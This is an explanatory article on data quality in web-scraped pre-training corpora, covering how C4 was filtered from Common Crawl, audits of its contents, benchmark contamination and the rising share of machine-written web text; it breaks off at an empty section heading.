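# Data quality in web-scraped pre-training corpora: C4, deduplication and corpus composition

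## From web crawl to training corpus: how C4 was made

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge of language and the world during pre-training, the long first stage of its training. Developers adjust the model's internal weights until it is good at predicting the text in a very large collection, the pre-training corpus. Most of this text comes from web pages. A typical page surrounds an article or product description with menus, cookie notices, adverts and links, and thousands of other pages may contain the same article word for word. Anyone who builds a corpus therefore has to decide which text to keep.

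The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is an early and well-documented example of such decisions. Engineers at Google built it in 2019 to train the T5 model, using a short list of hand-written rules. Researchers still compare newer corpora with C4.

### What pre-training involves and how researchers measure it

A program called a tokenizer uses a fixed vocabulary to split text into tokens, usually words or parts of words, for a model to read. Most language models learn to predict the next token from the ones before it. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) instead trained T5 to fill in the gaps left by removing 15% of the tokens in each passage at random. Both methods take the right answers from the text itself, so nobody has to label anything and developers can train on as much text as they can find.

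After pre-training T5, Raffel and colleagues trained it further on particular tasks. To measure what pre-training contributed, they also trained the same model on each task without it. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, the share of exactly right answers fell from 80.88% with pre-training to 50.31% without it. On English-to-French translation, the score barely changed (39.82 with pre-training, 39.77 without), because the dataset is so large that pre-training adds little.

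An experiment like this one, which removes or changes one ingredient and holds the rest fixed, is called an ablation. Much of the evidence on data quality comes from ablations in which researchers train two models in the same way on two versions of a corpus and compare the scores. Small differences mean little, since two runs on the same data also give slightly different scores. Raffel and colleagues trained their baseline model ten times and found a standard deviation of 0.235 points on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Repeating every other experiment was impractical, so they assumed the same spread throughout. They also concede that changing one factor at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of factors. For example, a setting that works best in a small model may not be the best in a larger one, and the same concern applies to data filters.

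The standard T5 run used about 34 billion tokens, less than a quarter of C4. It ended before completing one epoch, or full pass through the dataset, so the model trained on the same text twice only where C4 itself still contained duplicates.

Researchers can also test a model directly on text that they kept out of training. If the model gives the $i$-th of $N$ held-out tokens the probability $p_i$, its perplexity is

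$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Lower is better. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Unfortunately the number depends on the tokenizer, since short tokens are easier to guess than long ones. Bits per byte gets rid of this dependence by spreading the total error over the $B$ bytes of the text:

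$$\mathrm{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p_i = \frac{N}{B}\log_2 \mathrm{PPL}$$

Two models can predict a text equally well but have different perplexities because they split it into different numbers of tokens. If one model splits a 4,000-byte text into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 16, it needs 4 bits per token. If another splits the same text into 2,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 4, it needs 2 bits per token. Both need 4,000 bits for the whole text, or one bit per byte. Perplexity and bits per byte both still depend on which text the researchers held out. A model trained on a corpus full of news articles, for example, will tend to do well on news.

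### Common Crawl and the turn to web text

Google's engineers wanted a dataset that was clean, varied and huge, but could not find one. Google Research's *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5* (2020) explains that Wikipedia is well written but uniform in style and relatively small, while Common Crawl's web scrapes are enormous and diverse but of fairly low quality. The team therefore cleaned the scrapes, producing a corpus about a hundred times the size of Wikipedia. Later corpus builders have kept using web scrapes because they are so large. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, describe web corpora such as Common Crawl as the dominant source for training runs of trillions of tokens.

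Common Crawl is a non-profit that runs a crawler, a program that visits and saves web pages, and releases the results to the public in periodic snapshots. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a snapshot that took two weeks to collect. It holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, and 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive. Builders of text corpora use two of Common Crawl's file formats. WARC files contain the raw pages, including HTML, and take up 84.78 TiB compressed. WET files contain the plain text that Common Crawl extracted from those pages and take up 5.84 TiB.

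Starting from Common Crawl's WET files saves a corpus builder a great deal of work, but the builder has to deal with the unwanted text that the extraction leaves in. In 2019 Common Crawl produced around 20 TB of extracted text a month. Raffel and colleagues reported that most of it was not natural language but largely gibberish, menus, error messages and duplicate text.

The contents of Common Crawl's public archive are disputed. Common Crawl says that it collects freely available content and does not go behind paywalls. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* reported in November 2025 that the archive holds millions of news articles that readers normally pay for. He reported that this lets OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others train on the articles without paying the publishers.

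### The team and its constraints

Google has its own web scrape, which it uses for its search engine and which gives it more control over inappropriate content, but the T5 team could not use it. Orr's *9 Ways To See A Dataset* reports a July 2022 interview in which one of C4's makers explained that the team wanted to make a public dataset and that Google's lawyers made the final decision on what could go into it. The engineers therefore had to work from public material, so they used Common Crawl. The lawyers also barred them from releasing the finished text, so Google published the code that produces it instead.

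Nine engineers worked on T5, and none of them was "the dataset person". They lacked the time to curate web text by hand and were reluctant to decide what counts as good web content, and Google would not have let them publish their own list of banned words. They therefore used a public one, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", which has more than 400 entries. Engineers at the picture agency Shutterstock had written it to keep embarrassing words out of search suggestions, a much narrower job than judging whole web pages. The engineer Orr interviewed considered the filtering flawed but "the best bad option", and described the corpus as "haphazardly stitched together". This account is one engineer's recollection three years later, but it fits the filtering rules, which are simple and quick to apply.

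### The rules

Raffel and colleagues began with the extracted text of the April 2019 snapshot. Some of their rules removed single lines. They kept a line only if it had at least 3 words and ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. They also removed any line containing the word "Javascript", because many pages carry a notice asking visitors to switch it on.

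Other rules delete a whole page if it has fewer than 5 sentences or contains the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", a curly bracket (common in program code but rare in prose), or any word from the borrowed blocklist. The blocklist rule turned out to discard a good deal of harmless text by and about minorities. The team also used langdetect, a program that guesses the language of a text, and dropped every page that it did not classify as English with a probability of at least 0.99. Finally, where a span of three sentences occurred more than once in the dataset, the team kept only one occurrence.

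Secondary accounts differ on the minimum number of words and sentences, probably because Raffel and colleagues left both minimums out of the October 2019 version of their paper and added them later. A Dutch adaptation of the cleaning code on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, has the same values of 3 and 5.

Google's code for C4 contains rules that the paper omits. A copy of its functions appears in Hugging Face's *Update files from the datasets library (from 1.9.0)*, a record of edits to the site's C4 page. Before any cleaning starts, the code discards pages of more than 190,000 characters. It then deletes lines that end in an ellipsis or contain phrases such as "privacy policy" or "use cookies", and removes Wikipedia's citation marks.

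The order of the tests also matters. For each line, the code checks the final punctuation and the length before it looks for "lorem ipsum", curly brackets and banned words. A curly bracket in a line that fails the first checks doesn't remove the page, because the code has already discarded that line. Most lines of program code end in a semicolon or a bracket and so fail the punctuation check. A tutorial could therefore lose all its code and keep its prose, whereas the paper's wording implies that the whole page would be removed. The code also removes duplicates differently from the paper's description. It compares whole lines, ignoring capitalisation, and leaves each repeated line on only one page. It then counts the sentences again and drops any page that has fallen below the minimum. The build script, also on Hugging Face, runs the language test last, with a comment that cleaning may change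 a page's main language. The script is version 2.3.0, so Google had revised it at least a few times, and T5's training text may not have passed through exactly these steps.

### One page through the filter

Suppose the April 2019 snapshot includes a small garden shop's page about ferns. The page is invented, but it contains only common kinds of lines.

| Line on the page | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
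| Home · Shop · Guides · Contact | goes | no final punctuation |
| How to repot a fern | goes | no final punctuation |
| Ferns outgrow their pots every two years or so. Spring is the best time to move them. | stays | |
| You will need: | goes | a colon does not count |
| a larger pot, fresh compost, a trowel | goes | no final punctuation |
| Water the fern an hour before you start. Then ease it out, loosen the roots and set it in the new pot. | stays | |
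| Ferns grow best if you feed them lemonade once a week. | stays | |
| Good luck! | goes | only two words |
| Please enable JavaScript to see the comments. | goes | contains "Javascript" |
| We use cookies to improve your visit. | goes | cookie phrase (in the code, not in the paper) |
| Find us on Mill Lane. We open at nine. Parking is free. | goes | the same three sentences stand on every page of the site, and another page keeps them |

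Five sentences remain, exactly the minimum, so the page enters C4 without its title or its list of materials. If the author had left out the bad advice about lemonade, only four sentences would have remained and the filters would have removed the whole page. They would also have removed it if it had included a discount offer such as "Type {FERN10} at the checkout to save money.", because that line ends in a full stop and contains a curly bracket.

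### How much was left

Google released the code for making C4 instead of the text, so anyone who wanted the dataset had to recreate it. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists a download of 202 KiB for a dataset of 807 GiB. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) pointed out that running the scripts cost thousands of dollars. They ran them and put the result online in three versions, so that others could see what each stage had removed.

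| Version | Documents | Tokens | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification only | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 TB |
| All rules except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | 380 GB |
| Final C4 | 365 million | 156 billion | 305 GB |

Dodge and colleagues counted tokens with a tool that splits text roughly into words, so T5's own tokenizer would give higher counts. Their file sizes are well below the 750 GB that Raffel and colleagues report because the files are compressed.

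The cleaning rules and the removal of duplicates together discarded about 86% of the English text. The blocklist then removed 30 million pages containing 42 billion tokens, which was 8% of the remaining pages but a fifth of the remaining tokens. The removed pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. A long page is more likely to contain one of the 400 blocked words, whatever its topic.

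FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC have largely replaced C4 among open English web corpora for training new models. Their builders extract the main text from each page, which C4's did not, and select pages with trained classifiers as well as fixed rules (FineWeb uses a classifier for its educational subset). C4 is still used as a fixed dataset for benchmarks. Google's *Source code for maxtext.input_pipeline.tfds_data_processing_c4_mlperf* shows that MaxText, the company's code library for training language models, has a pipeline that feeds C4 to a GPT-3 model for MLPerf, an industry benchmark of training speed. Some of C4's rules are also still used in less strict form. NVIDIA's documentation page *stages.text.filters.heuristic_filter* credits C4 for a filter that discards a document if more than 30% of its sentences end in an ellipsis, and for another that discards a document if more than 40%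 of its paragraphs contain phrases such as "terms of use".

### What "quality" means

People who call a corpus high-quality may mean that its text is clean, that it is true, or that a model trained on it scores higher on tests. C4's rules aim at clean text, which is the easiest of these to check by machine. The fern page shows how far clean text can be from true text. The rules kept the lemonade sentence, which is grammatical and properly punctuated but wrong, and removed an accurate list of materials because it lacked a full stop.

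Google Research reports that filtering C4 improved T5's results overall, but this finding depends on the choice of tasks. Raffel and colleagues grouped source code with offensive language and placeholder text as material unlikely to help with any of the tasks they were considering, such as translation, summarization and question answering. A developer who wants a model to write programs would want the pages that the curly-bracket rule was meant to remove.

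A corpus can also support good benchmark scores while containing false text. Audits found conspiracy theories and other misinformation in C4, but according to Orr, it was "clean enough" for a model that had to do well on standard benchmarks. These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can process the text it is given, and a model can learn to do that nearly as well from false articles as from true ones. Gan and colleagues divide quality into separate properties and compare several pipelines on each. They judge that C4 addresses harmful content, partly captures quality of expression, and does not address factual accuracy. They built one of the competing pipelines themselves and gave it full marks on every property, but they are clearly right about C4 and accuracy, since none of C4's rules tests whether a sentence is true.

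## What audits found inside C4 and similar corpora

C4's filtering rules do not reveal what the remaining 365 million documents contain. Dodge and colleagues, who recreated the corpus in 2021, also audited it by tracing the text to its source websites, searching it for test questions and counting the positive and negative words near the names of ethnic groups. Later researchers ran similar checks on other corpora and found some of the same faults on a larger scale.

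### Where C4's text comes from

Google's searchable collection of patents, patents.google.com, supplies more of C4's text than any other website. Wikipedia, newspapers and publishers of scientific papers also rank high. Patents come first because they are so long. Dodge and colleagues counted only about 90,700 of them, or roughly one document in 4,000. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) ranked sites by number of pages instead and found nytimes.com at the top, with less than 0.05% of pages.

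C4 contains more than 365 million documents, each taken from a single web address. The audit's text describes them as 365 million "domains", but its table shows that the figure is the number of documents. One domain can supply thousands of documents, so C4 covers far fewer than 365 million websites.

Dodge and colleagues estimated which countries C4's pages come from by locating the servers behind 175,000 randomly chosen URLs. The United States hosts 51.3% of these pages. India, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations in the world, hosts only 3.4% as many as the United States, or less than 2% of the sample. The Philippines, Pakistan and Nigeria host 0.1%, 0.06% and 0.03% as many as the United States. A server's location is only a rough guide to a page's origin, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent space in an American data centre. The counts therefore probably understate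 how much of C4 people in these countries wrote, by an unknown amount.

The patents also brought machine-made text into the corpus. More than a tenth of them come from patent offices that require a language other than English, such as those of Japan, China and South Korea, and Google's site translates such patents into English by machine. That share is an upper limit on machine translations from these offices, because some also accept translations that applicants supply. For some older patents, a program had to read the words from a scanned page before translation, so errors could enter at both steps. All this text predates the spread of pages written by language models, which are a larger problem for newer crawls.

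### Positive and negative words near "Jewish" and "Arab"

Researchers had often assumed that models pick up their prejudices from pre-training text, but few had been able to examine it. Dodge and colleagues first tested UnifiedQA, a version of T5 further trained to answer questions. They gave it 294,000 questions that each named people from two ethnic groups and asked, for example, which of them was a bad driver, with no evidence pointing to either person. The model's choices favoured "Jewish" 67.1% of the time and "Arab" 37.0% of the time.

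They then searched C4 for paragraphs containing "Jewish" or "Arab" and counted the words in them that usually express approval or disapproval. Near "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". This 7.5-point gap depends a good deal on the word list, as two other lists gave gaps of 1.4 and 2.0 points. It also depends on the source. The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and practically zero in Al Jazeera's.

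Dodge and colleagues caution that they did not show a causal link between these word counts and the model's answers. UnifiedQA's later training could also have contributed to its preferences. The word counts also measure attitudes only roughly, because a report about a war contains many negative words whatever its author thinks of the people involved. To establish a cause, researchers would have to train the same model on versions of C4 with different mixes of text.

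### The same checks on ten corpora

Elazar and colleagues built tools for counting and searching text in very large collections and applied them to ten corpora, including C4, the Pile and RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's LLaMA model. To find exact duplicates, they computed a short fingerprint of each document and looked for repeated fingerprints. C4 had no duplicate documents, as expected from its cleaning rules. About half of RedPajama's documents were duplicates, as were over 60% of the Pile's, mainly because the Pile's builders deliberately included some sources several times. OSCAR, another corpus made from Common Crawl, contained 1.8 million copies of a notice telling forum visitors to register.

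They also plotted the number of documents of each length. In ordinary text the curve should be smooth, so a spike at one exact length suggests that a program produced or cut the documents. In C4, the spikes included pages from a telephone directory site that were identical except for the number, and pages of shuffled keywords that were probably meant to attract search engines. A search for exact duplicates misses these pages because each differs slightly from the next. In the Pile, nearly 1% of documents are exactly 8,194 characters long because they come from a collection of mathematics problems cut to that length.

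Personal details are common in web text. Elazar and colleagues estimate that C4 contains 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers. For mC4-en, the English part of a multilingual successor to C4, the estimates are 201 million and 4 billion. They used search patterns that sometimes match the wrong text. When they checked 100 examples of each kind by hand, 92% of the phone numbers sampled from C4 were real, but only 66% of those from mC4-en were. Estimates of toxic language are even less certain. An automatic classifier flagged between 1% and 16.5% of documents, depending on the corpus, while a taxonomy of toxic language flagged between 0.01% and 16.6%.

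All ten corpora are in English. For many other languages, auditors must first check whether a corpus contains the language on its label. In *Quality at a Glance*, Caswell, Kreutzer and colleagues (2021) asked 51 volunteers, who between them spoke 70 languages, to judge the language and quality of the text in five public multilingual corpora. Dodge and colleagues cite this audit when they warn that language identification works disproportionately well for English, and that much of their analysis of C4 may not hold for other languages.

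### Test questions in the training text

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items. If those items also appear in the pre-training corpus, a model may score well because it remembers them. Dodge and colleagues distinguish two kinds of this benchmark contamination. In the more serious kind, the corpus contains both the inputs and the answers, so the model can reproduce the answers. In the other, the corpus contains only the inputs, such as a sentence to classify. This can still mislead when developers test a model with few or no worked examples, because they assume the material is new to it.

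Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact matches with test items, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. They searched for the reference answers from text-generation tasks and the inputs from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

| Test set | Text they searched for | Share found in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| TIFU-short (summaries of Reddit posts) | answer | 24.88% |
| XSum (summaries of news articles) | answer | 15.49% |
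| WikiBio (biographies written from tables of facts) | answer | 3.72% |
| TIFU-long (longer summaries of Reddit posts) | answer | 1.87% |
| QNLI sentences (GLUE) | input | 53.6% |
| MNLI premises (GLUE) | input | 15.2% |
| QNLI questions (GLUE) | input | 1.8% |

Single sentences match more often than long passages, which partly explains the wide range. The highest and lowest figures for GLUE both come from QNLI, in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The sentences come from Wikipedia, which C4 also includes, while annotators wrote the questions themselves.

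Test items can enter a crawl because the test's makers took text from the web or because someone posted the finished test online. Dodge and colleagues found copies of many classification tests on GitHub, but when they searched the unfiltered snapshot for those tests, they found none with labels. C4's contamination therefore seems to come from web pages that test makers had used as source material. Finding a test's summary in the corpus also doesn't prove that the article it summarizes was on the same page.

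Elazar and colleagues used a definition that was stricter in one respect, counting a test item as contaminated only if a single document contained all its input parts. They checked 82 datasets whose items have at least two parts. In 15 of these, at least 5% of items were contaminated in at least one of four corpora. RedPajama was the worst affected, with more than half the items of eight datasets and every item of COPA, a test of causal reasoning. These figures are upper limits for exact matches, because a long document can contain all the parts of an item in unrelated places.

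### How developers search for leaked items

Most developers look for n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, that occur in both the corpus and a test. OpenAI used runs of up to 13 words for GPT-3 in 2020, and 13 is still a common choice. OpenAI discovered only after training that a bug had left some test items in the data. Retraining would have cost too much, so the company estimated the effect on the scores.

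Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) recently used this method in *MobileLLM-R2*, which describes a small model from Meta. They deleted every document that shared 13 consecutive words with any item in their evaluation sets. This removed 2.3 million documents, containing 0.4% of the tokens in their pool. *FLUX* (2026) reports a far lower rate, with a search for nine benchmarks that removed only 243 of about 62 million documents. The two results are hard to compare because a contamination rate depends on the tests and the matching rule used. Meta's tests included mathematics and code, and one shared phrase was enough to delete a long document, whereas the FLUX search required a document's similarity score to pass a threshold.

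*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports the share of test items that overlap with the corpora, instead of the share of documents. A search for 13-word matches between samples from four corpora and 12 benchmarks found overlap in under 0.3% of items for nine of the benchmarks. The overlap had no noticeable effect on the comparison between the researchers' data filter and random selection. In one setting, the filter's advantage was 2.05 points with the overlapping items and 2.10 without them. Both results account only for copies that share 13 words with a test item.

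Such a search can miss a test question that appears on a web page with one word replaced. Suppose a test includes the question "A baker sells 48 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does she sell altogether?" If a web page has the same problem with "rolls" in place of "loaves", the longest run of words they share is "in the morning and half as many in the afternoon how many". That is 12 words, one short of the 13 needed for a match, although anyone who has learned the answer to one problem knows the answer to the other.

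Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates of test items in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose training data is public. They searched 1% of its pre-training text and all of its later training data. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, picked out candidates, and a language model judged whether each was a semantic duplicate. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76% of problems from the programming site CodeForces. OpenAI's 13-word rule would have removed 6.09% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10% of the MBPP ones. Combining all the methods they tested (five on the CodeForces duplicates and seven on the MBPP ones) would have removed only 10.87% and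 0.57%.

Their definition of a duplicate is broad, however, and includes any training example from which a model could learn enough to solve the test item. One of their examples is a function that flattens a nested list, which is a standard programming exercise. Removing every such exercise would take away much of what a model needs to learn to program.

### What leaked items do to scores

The presence of a test item in a corpus does not show that it changed a model's score, so researchers measure the effect by adding test items to clean text and training models on the result. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks between 4 and 144 times each. Their largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), correctly answered 52% of unseen questions, 68% of those inserted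 four times, 82% of those inserted 12 times and 95% of those inserted 144 times.

These models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, as the 2022 Chinchilla study recommended. Developers now usually train for much longer, which weakens the effect. When Bordt and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on 15 times the recommended amount, 12 copies of a question no longer made a detectable difference. The timing of the copies also matters. When the researchers added four copies of several benchmarks to a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model's data, its scores rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, all on clean text, 87% of that gain had disappeared. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the forgetting experiment with a similar outcome, except that questions with 144 copies kept a significant advantage. The researchers suspect that those questions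 happened to be easier.

Larger models need fewer copies of test items in the corpus for their accuracy to rise. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and found that a single copy raised accuracy on three test sets when the corpus had 100 billion tokens. The same number of copies had less effect in a corpus five times as large. The models had mostly memorized individual items. They improved little or not at all on other questions from the same tests, and got worse on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

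Longer answers are harder to memorize. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems that require written solutions. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the share of correct solutions. At around 100 copies, about 2% of the largest model's training tokens, the scores jumped. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

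*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) found gains that did survive rewording. Singh invented multiple-choice programming tasks that gave no clue to which of four answers was right, then revealed the answers to some models during fine-tuning, a short further round of training. Accuracy rose by 3.2 to 10.7 points on the original tasks and by 2.8 to 10.3 points on reworded or restructured versions. Both results can be right, because Singh's models only had to remember which of four options went with a task, whereas Schaeffer's had to reproduce a whole solution.

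Fine-tuning can also teach a model the style of a test. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When they mixed in such copies at four in 10,000, the rate they had estimated for real training data, accuracy on unseen items rose by 10 to 11 points. They had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so the experiment shows what such contamination could do but does not explain Olmo 3's actual score. Like Singh's result, it may also overstate the effect of the same text in a long pre-training run.

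Some released models have clearly memorized tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment on four base models, which have been pre-trained but not yet trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a test question with a few solved examples and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in their original order and with their answers, and in one case copied a misspelling. Over the whole experiment, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz. The order suggests that its training data included whole test files, not just scattered web pages that quoted a question.

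The researchers then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, marking every recited item wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. The correction is probably too severe for ERNIE, which might have solved some of those items anyway, and it may be too lenient for the other models, since a model can benefit from a leaked item without reciting it.

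### Pages the crawler never fetched

Audits like these examine only the pages that a crawler saved. As Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, point out, no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched. The three work at the Common Crawl Foundation and estimate the missing share from the overlap between crawls, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by marking some animals and seeing how many they catch again. Suppose each crawl fetches a random fraction $c$ of a pool of pages, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the pool survives from one crawl to the next. The share of one crawl's pages that turn up again $\Delta t$ crawls later is then

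$$g(\Delta t) = c\,\alpha^{\Delta t}$$

If 45% of the pages reappear in the next crawl and 40.5% in the one after that, the survival rate is 40.5% / 45% = 0.9, and the coverage is 45% / 0.9 = 50%.

*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris and Paris, 2026) applied this method to 15 crawls of German academic websites and found that a crawl covered about 46% of the addresses it could have reached. For Common Crawl, Paris and colleagues counted domains instead of single pages. Because the simple formula did not fit, they added a permanent core of domains that every crawl visits. They estimate that this core makes up about 40% of the pool and put coverage at about 78% per crawl. The pool includes only domains that Common Crawl's own rules allow it to find. Domain coverage is also weak evidence of how many of each site's pages the crawler saved.

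Common Crawl decides what to fetch mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely links connect a site to the rest of the web. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), Ostendorff, who works at the Common Crawl Foundation, compared how fully Common Crawl had crawled each site with the share of the site's saved pages that passed a quality filter. The correlation was −0.08, so Common Crawl was not fetching more from the sites with better pages. This is unsurprising, since Common Crawl set out to sample the web for many purposes, not only training language models.

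Ostendorff simulated a crawler that fetches three pages from each site, scores them, and fetches more only from sites with high scores. With a small budget, it collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every site to the same depth. The simulation used pages that Common Crawl had already saved, and Ostendorff did not train a model on the result. This approach could also reduce the share of languages and regions that the classifiers score poorly.

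Ostendorff estimates that Common Crawl did not fetch about 58 million high-quality pages for one snapshot from early 2024, even though it already had their addresses. The estimate depends on the assumption that a site's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones. Many of the missing pages belong to national and regional news publishers and to archives of scholarly work. Sites under .uk account for 23% of the missing pages but only 6.1% of the hosts.

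## Ageing crawls and machine-generated text

A crawl records the web as it was on a certain date. C4's pages come from April 2019, so they contain nothing about the COVID-19 pandemic. They also contain almost no text written by language models, though they do include machine-translated patents. Newer snapshots contain more recent facts, but also a large and growing amount of text written by language models.

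### How a crawl's date affects a model

To measure the effect of age, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, rebuilt C4 from Common Crawl data collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version and tested all four on five tasks with dated examples, two using news articles, two using tweets and one using scientific papers. For each task, they fine-tuned every model separately on each year's examples and tested it on every year's. This let them separate the effect of old pre-training text from that of old fine-tuning examples.

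Performance fell by an average of 0.41 points for each year between the pre-training text and the test. The declines were largest on the two news tasks, at 0.59 and 0.73 points. A year's gap between fine-tuning and test lowered performance much more, by 2.84 points, but fine-tuning on examples from the test year did not make up for pre-training on text from a different year. Performance fell more steeply when the test was newer than the crawl than when it was older. When Longpre and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of only 20 million parameters, the average decline was 0.08 points and they found no clear effect. They suggest that such small models may lack the capacity to pick up subtle differences between periods.

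The four versions of C4 differ in more than their dates. The newer ones, for example, contain more varied text and score lower on an automatic measure of quality. A general difference in quality should help or hurt a model on tests from every year, but the model trained on the 2022 version did worse than earlier ones on tests from the Obama years. This suggests that the match between the dates of the training data and the tests is what matters.

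This complicates comparisons between C4 and its successors, since a newer corpus may do better on a recent benchmark partly because its text is more recent. The experiment also stops at 2022, and machine-written pages became common only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year.

### How much of the web language models write

Recent measurements of the share of online content generated by AI range from 10% to 50%, largely because researchers counted different things. These figures are far below the 90% that the European police agency Europol estimated in 2022 for 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

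*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, checked random English pages from Common Crawl. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and corrected for the errors of its detectors. Others looked only at new material. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, sampled 55,400 articles from Common Crawl and sorted them by publication date. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) instead counted whole websites whose prose is mostly machine-written.

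| Study | What it counted | Detector | Period | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | Open Pangram | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | pages with at least 500 characters of main text | Open Pangram, Binoculars | August 2026 | 23.6% |
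| Visokay and colleagues | the English-only pages among these | Open Pangram, Binoculars | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | new English websites | Pangram v3 | mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | new English articles | Pangram, GPTZero, Copyleaks | early 2026 | 49.9% |
| He and Govindan | English websites | Binoculars | January–July 2026 | 20.9% |

All of these except the last two count pages that a person wrote and a model then edited heavily. Graphite counts an article only if most of it seems to be machine-written or machine-assisted, and He and Govindan try to exclude sites where a model only polished human writing. The boundary is hard to draw because many articles are now written partly by people and partly by machines, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out.

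### How the detectors work and how they err

Pangram's detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Open Pangram is a free version built on a small Llama model. Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples, measures how improbable a text is under one language model and divides the result by how improbable a second, closely related model's predictions are under the first. A low ratio suggests machine writing, because language models tend to choose words that other language models rate as probable.

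On RAID, a benchmark of English texts from many models, Open Pangram and Binoculars each catch about 72% of the machine-written examples. On texts that people wrote together with a model, however, Open Pangram flags 94% and Binoculars 34%. Open Pangram also wrongly flags 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, and 28.5% of pages that contain English and another language. In languages other than English, it catches only 36% of machine-written benchmark texts. Binoculars tends to mistake well-known text for machine output, because text that was in a language model's training data is more predictable to the model. He and Govindan's method, which uses Binoculars, labelled a site that hosts the Bible as machine-written.

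If a detector's error rates are known, a researcher can correct for them. Suppose that a share $\theta$ of pages is machine-written, and that the detector catches a fraction $s$ of those pages but also flags a fraction $f$ of the human-written ones. The share of pages it flags is then

$$q = s\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

If the detector flags 18% of pages, catches 70% of machine text and wrongly flags 5% of human text, the true share of machine text is (18 − 5)/(70 − 5), or 20%. If it catches only 50% of machine text, the true share is about 29%.

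Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. They estimated the false-alarm rate from pages crawled before 2022, which contain almost no machine text, and the miss rate from benchmarks. The miss rate is the less reliable estimate, because benchmark texts may differ from ordinary web pages. Binoculars flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in recent snapshots, although both perform equally well on RAID. In the statistical model, Binoculars therefore misses most machine text on real pages, so the overall estimate depends mainly on Open Pangram.

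Visokay and colleagues estimate the true share at 22.9–24.4%, assuming that the detectors' error rates changed only once, when the new language models arrived. The estimate rose to 27.7% when the researchers assumed no change, and fell to between 9% and 22% in a small trial that let the false-alarm rate change gradually. A quarter of pages is a reasonable working figure, but it is much less certain than the first range suggests.

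### Why the estimates differ

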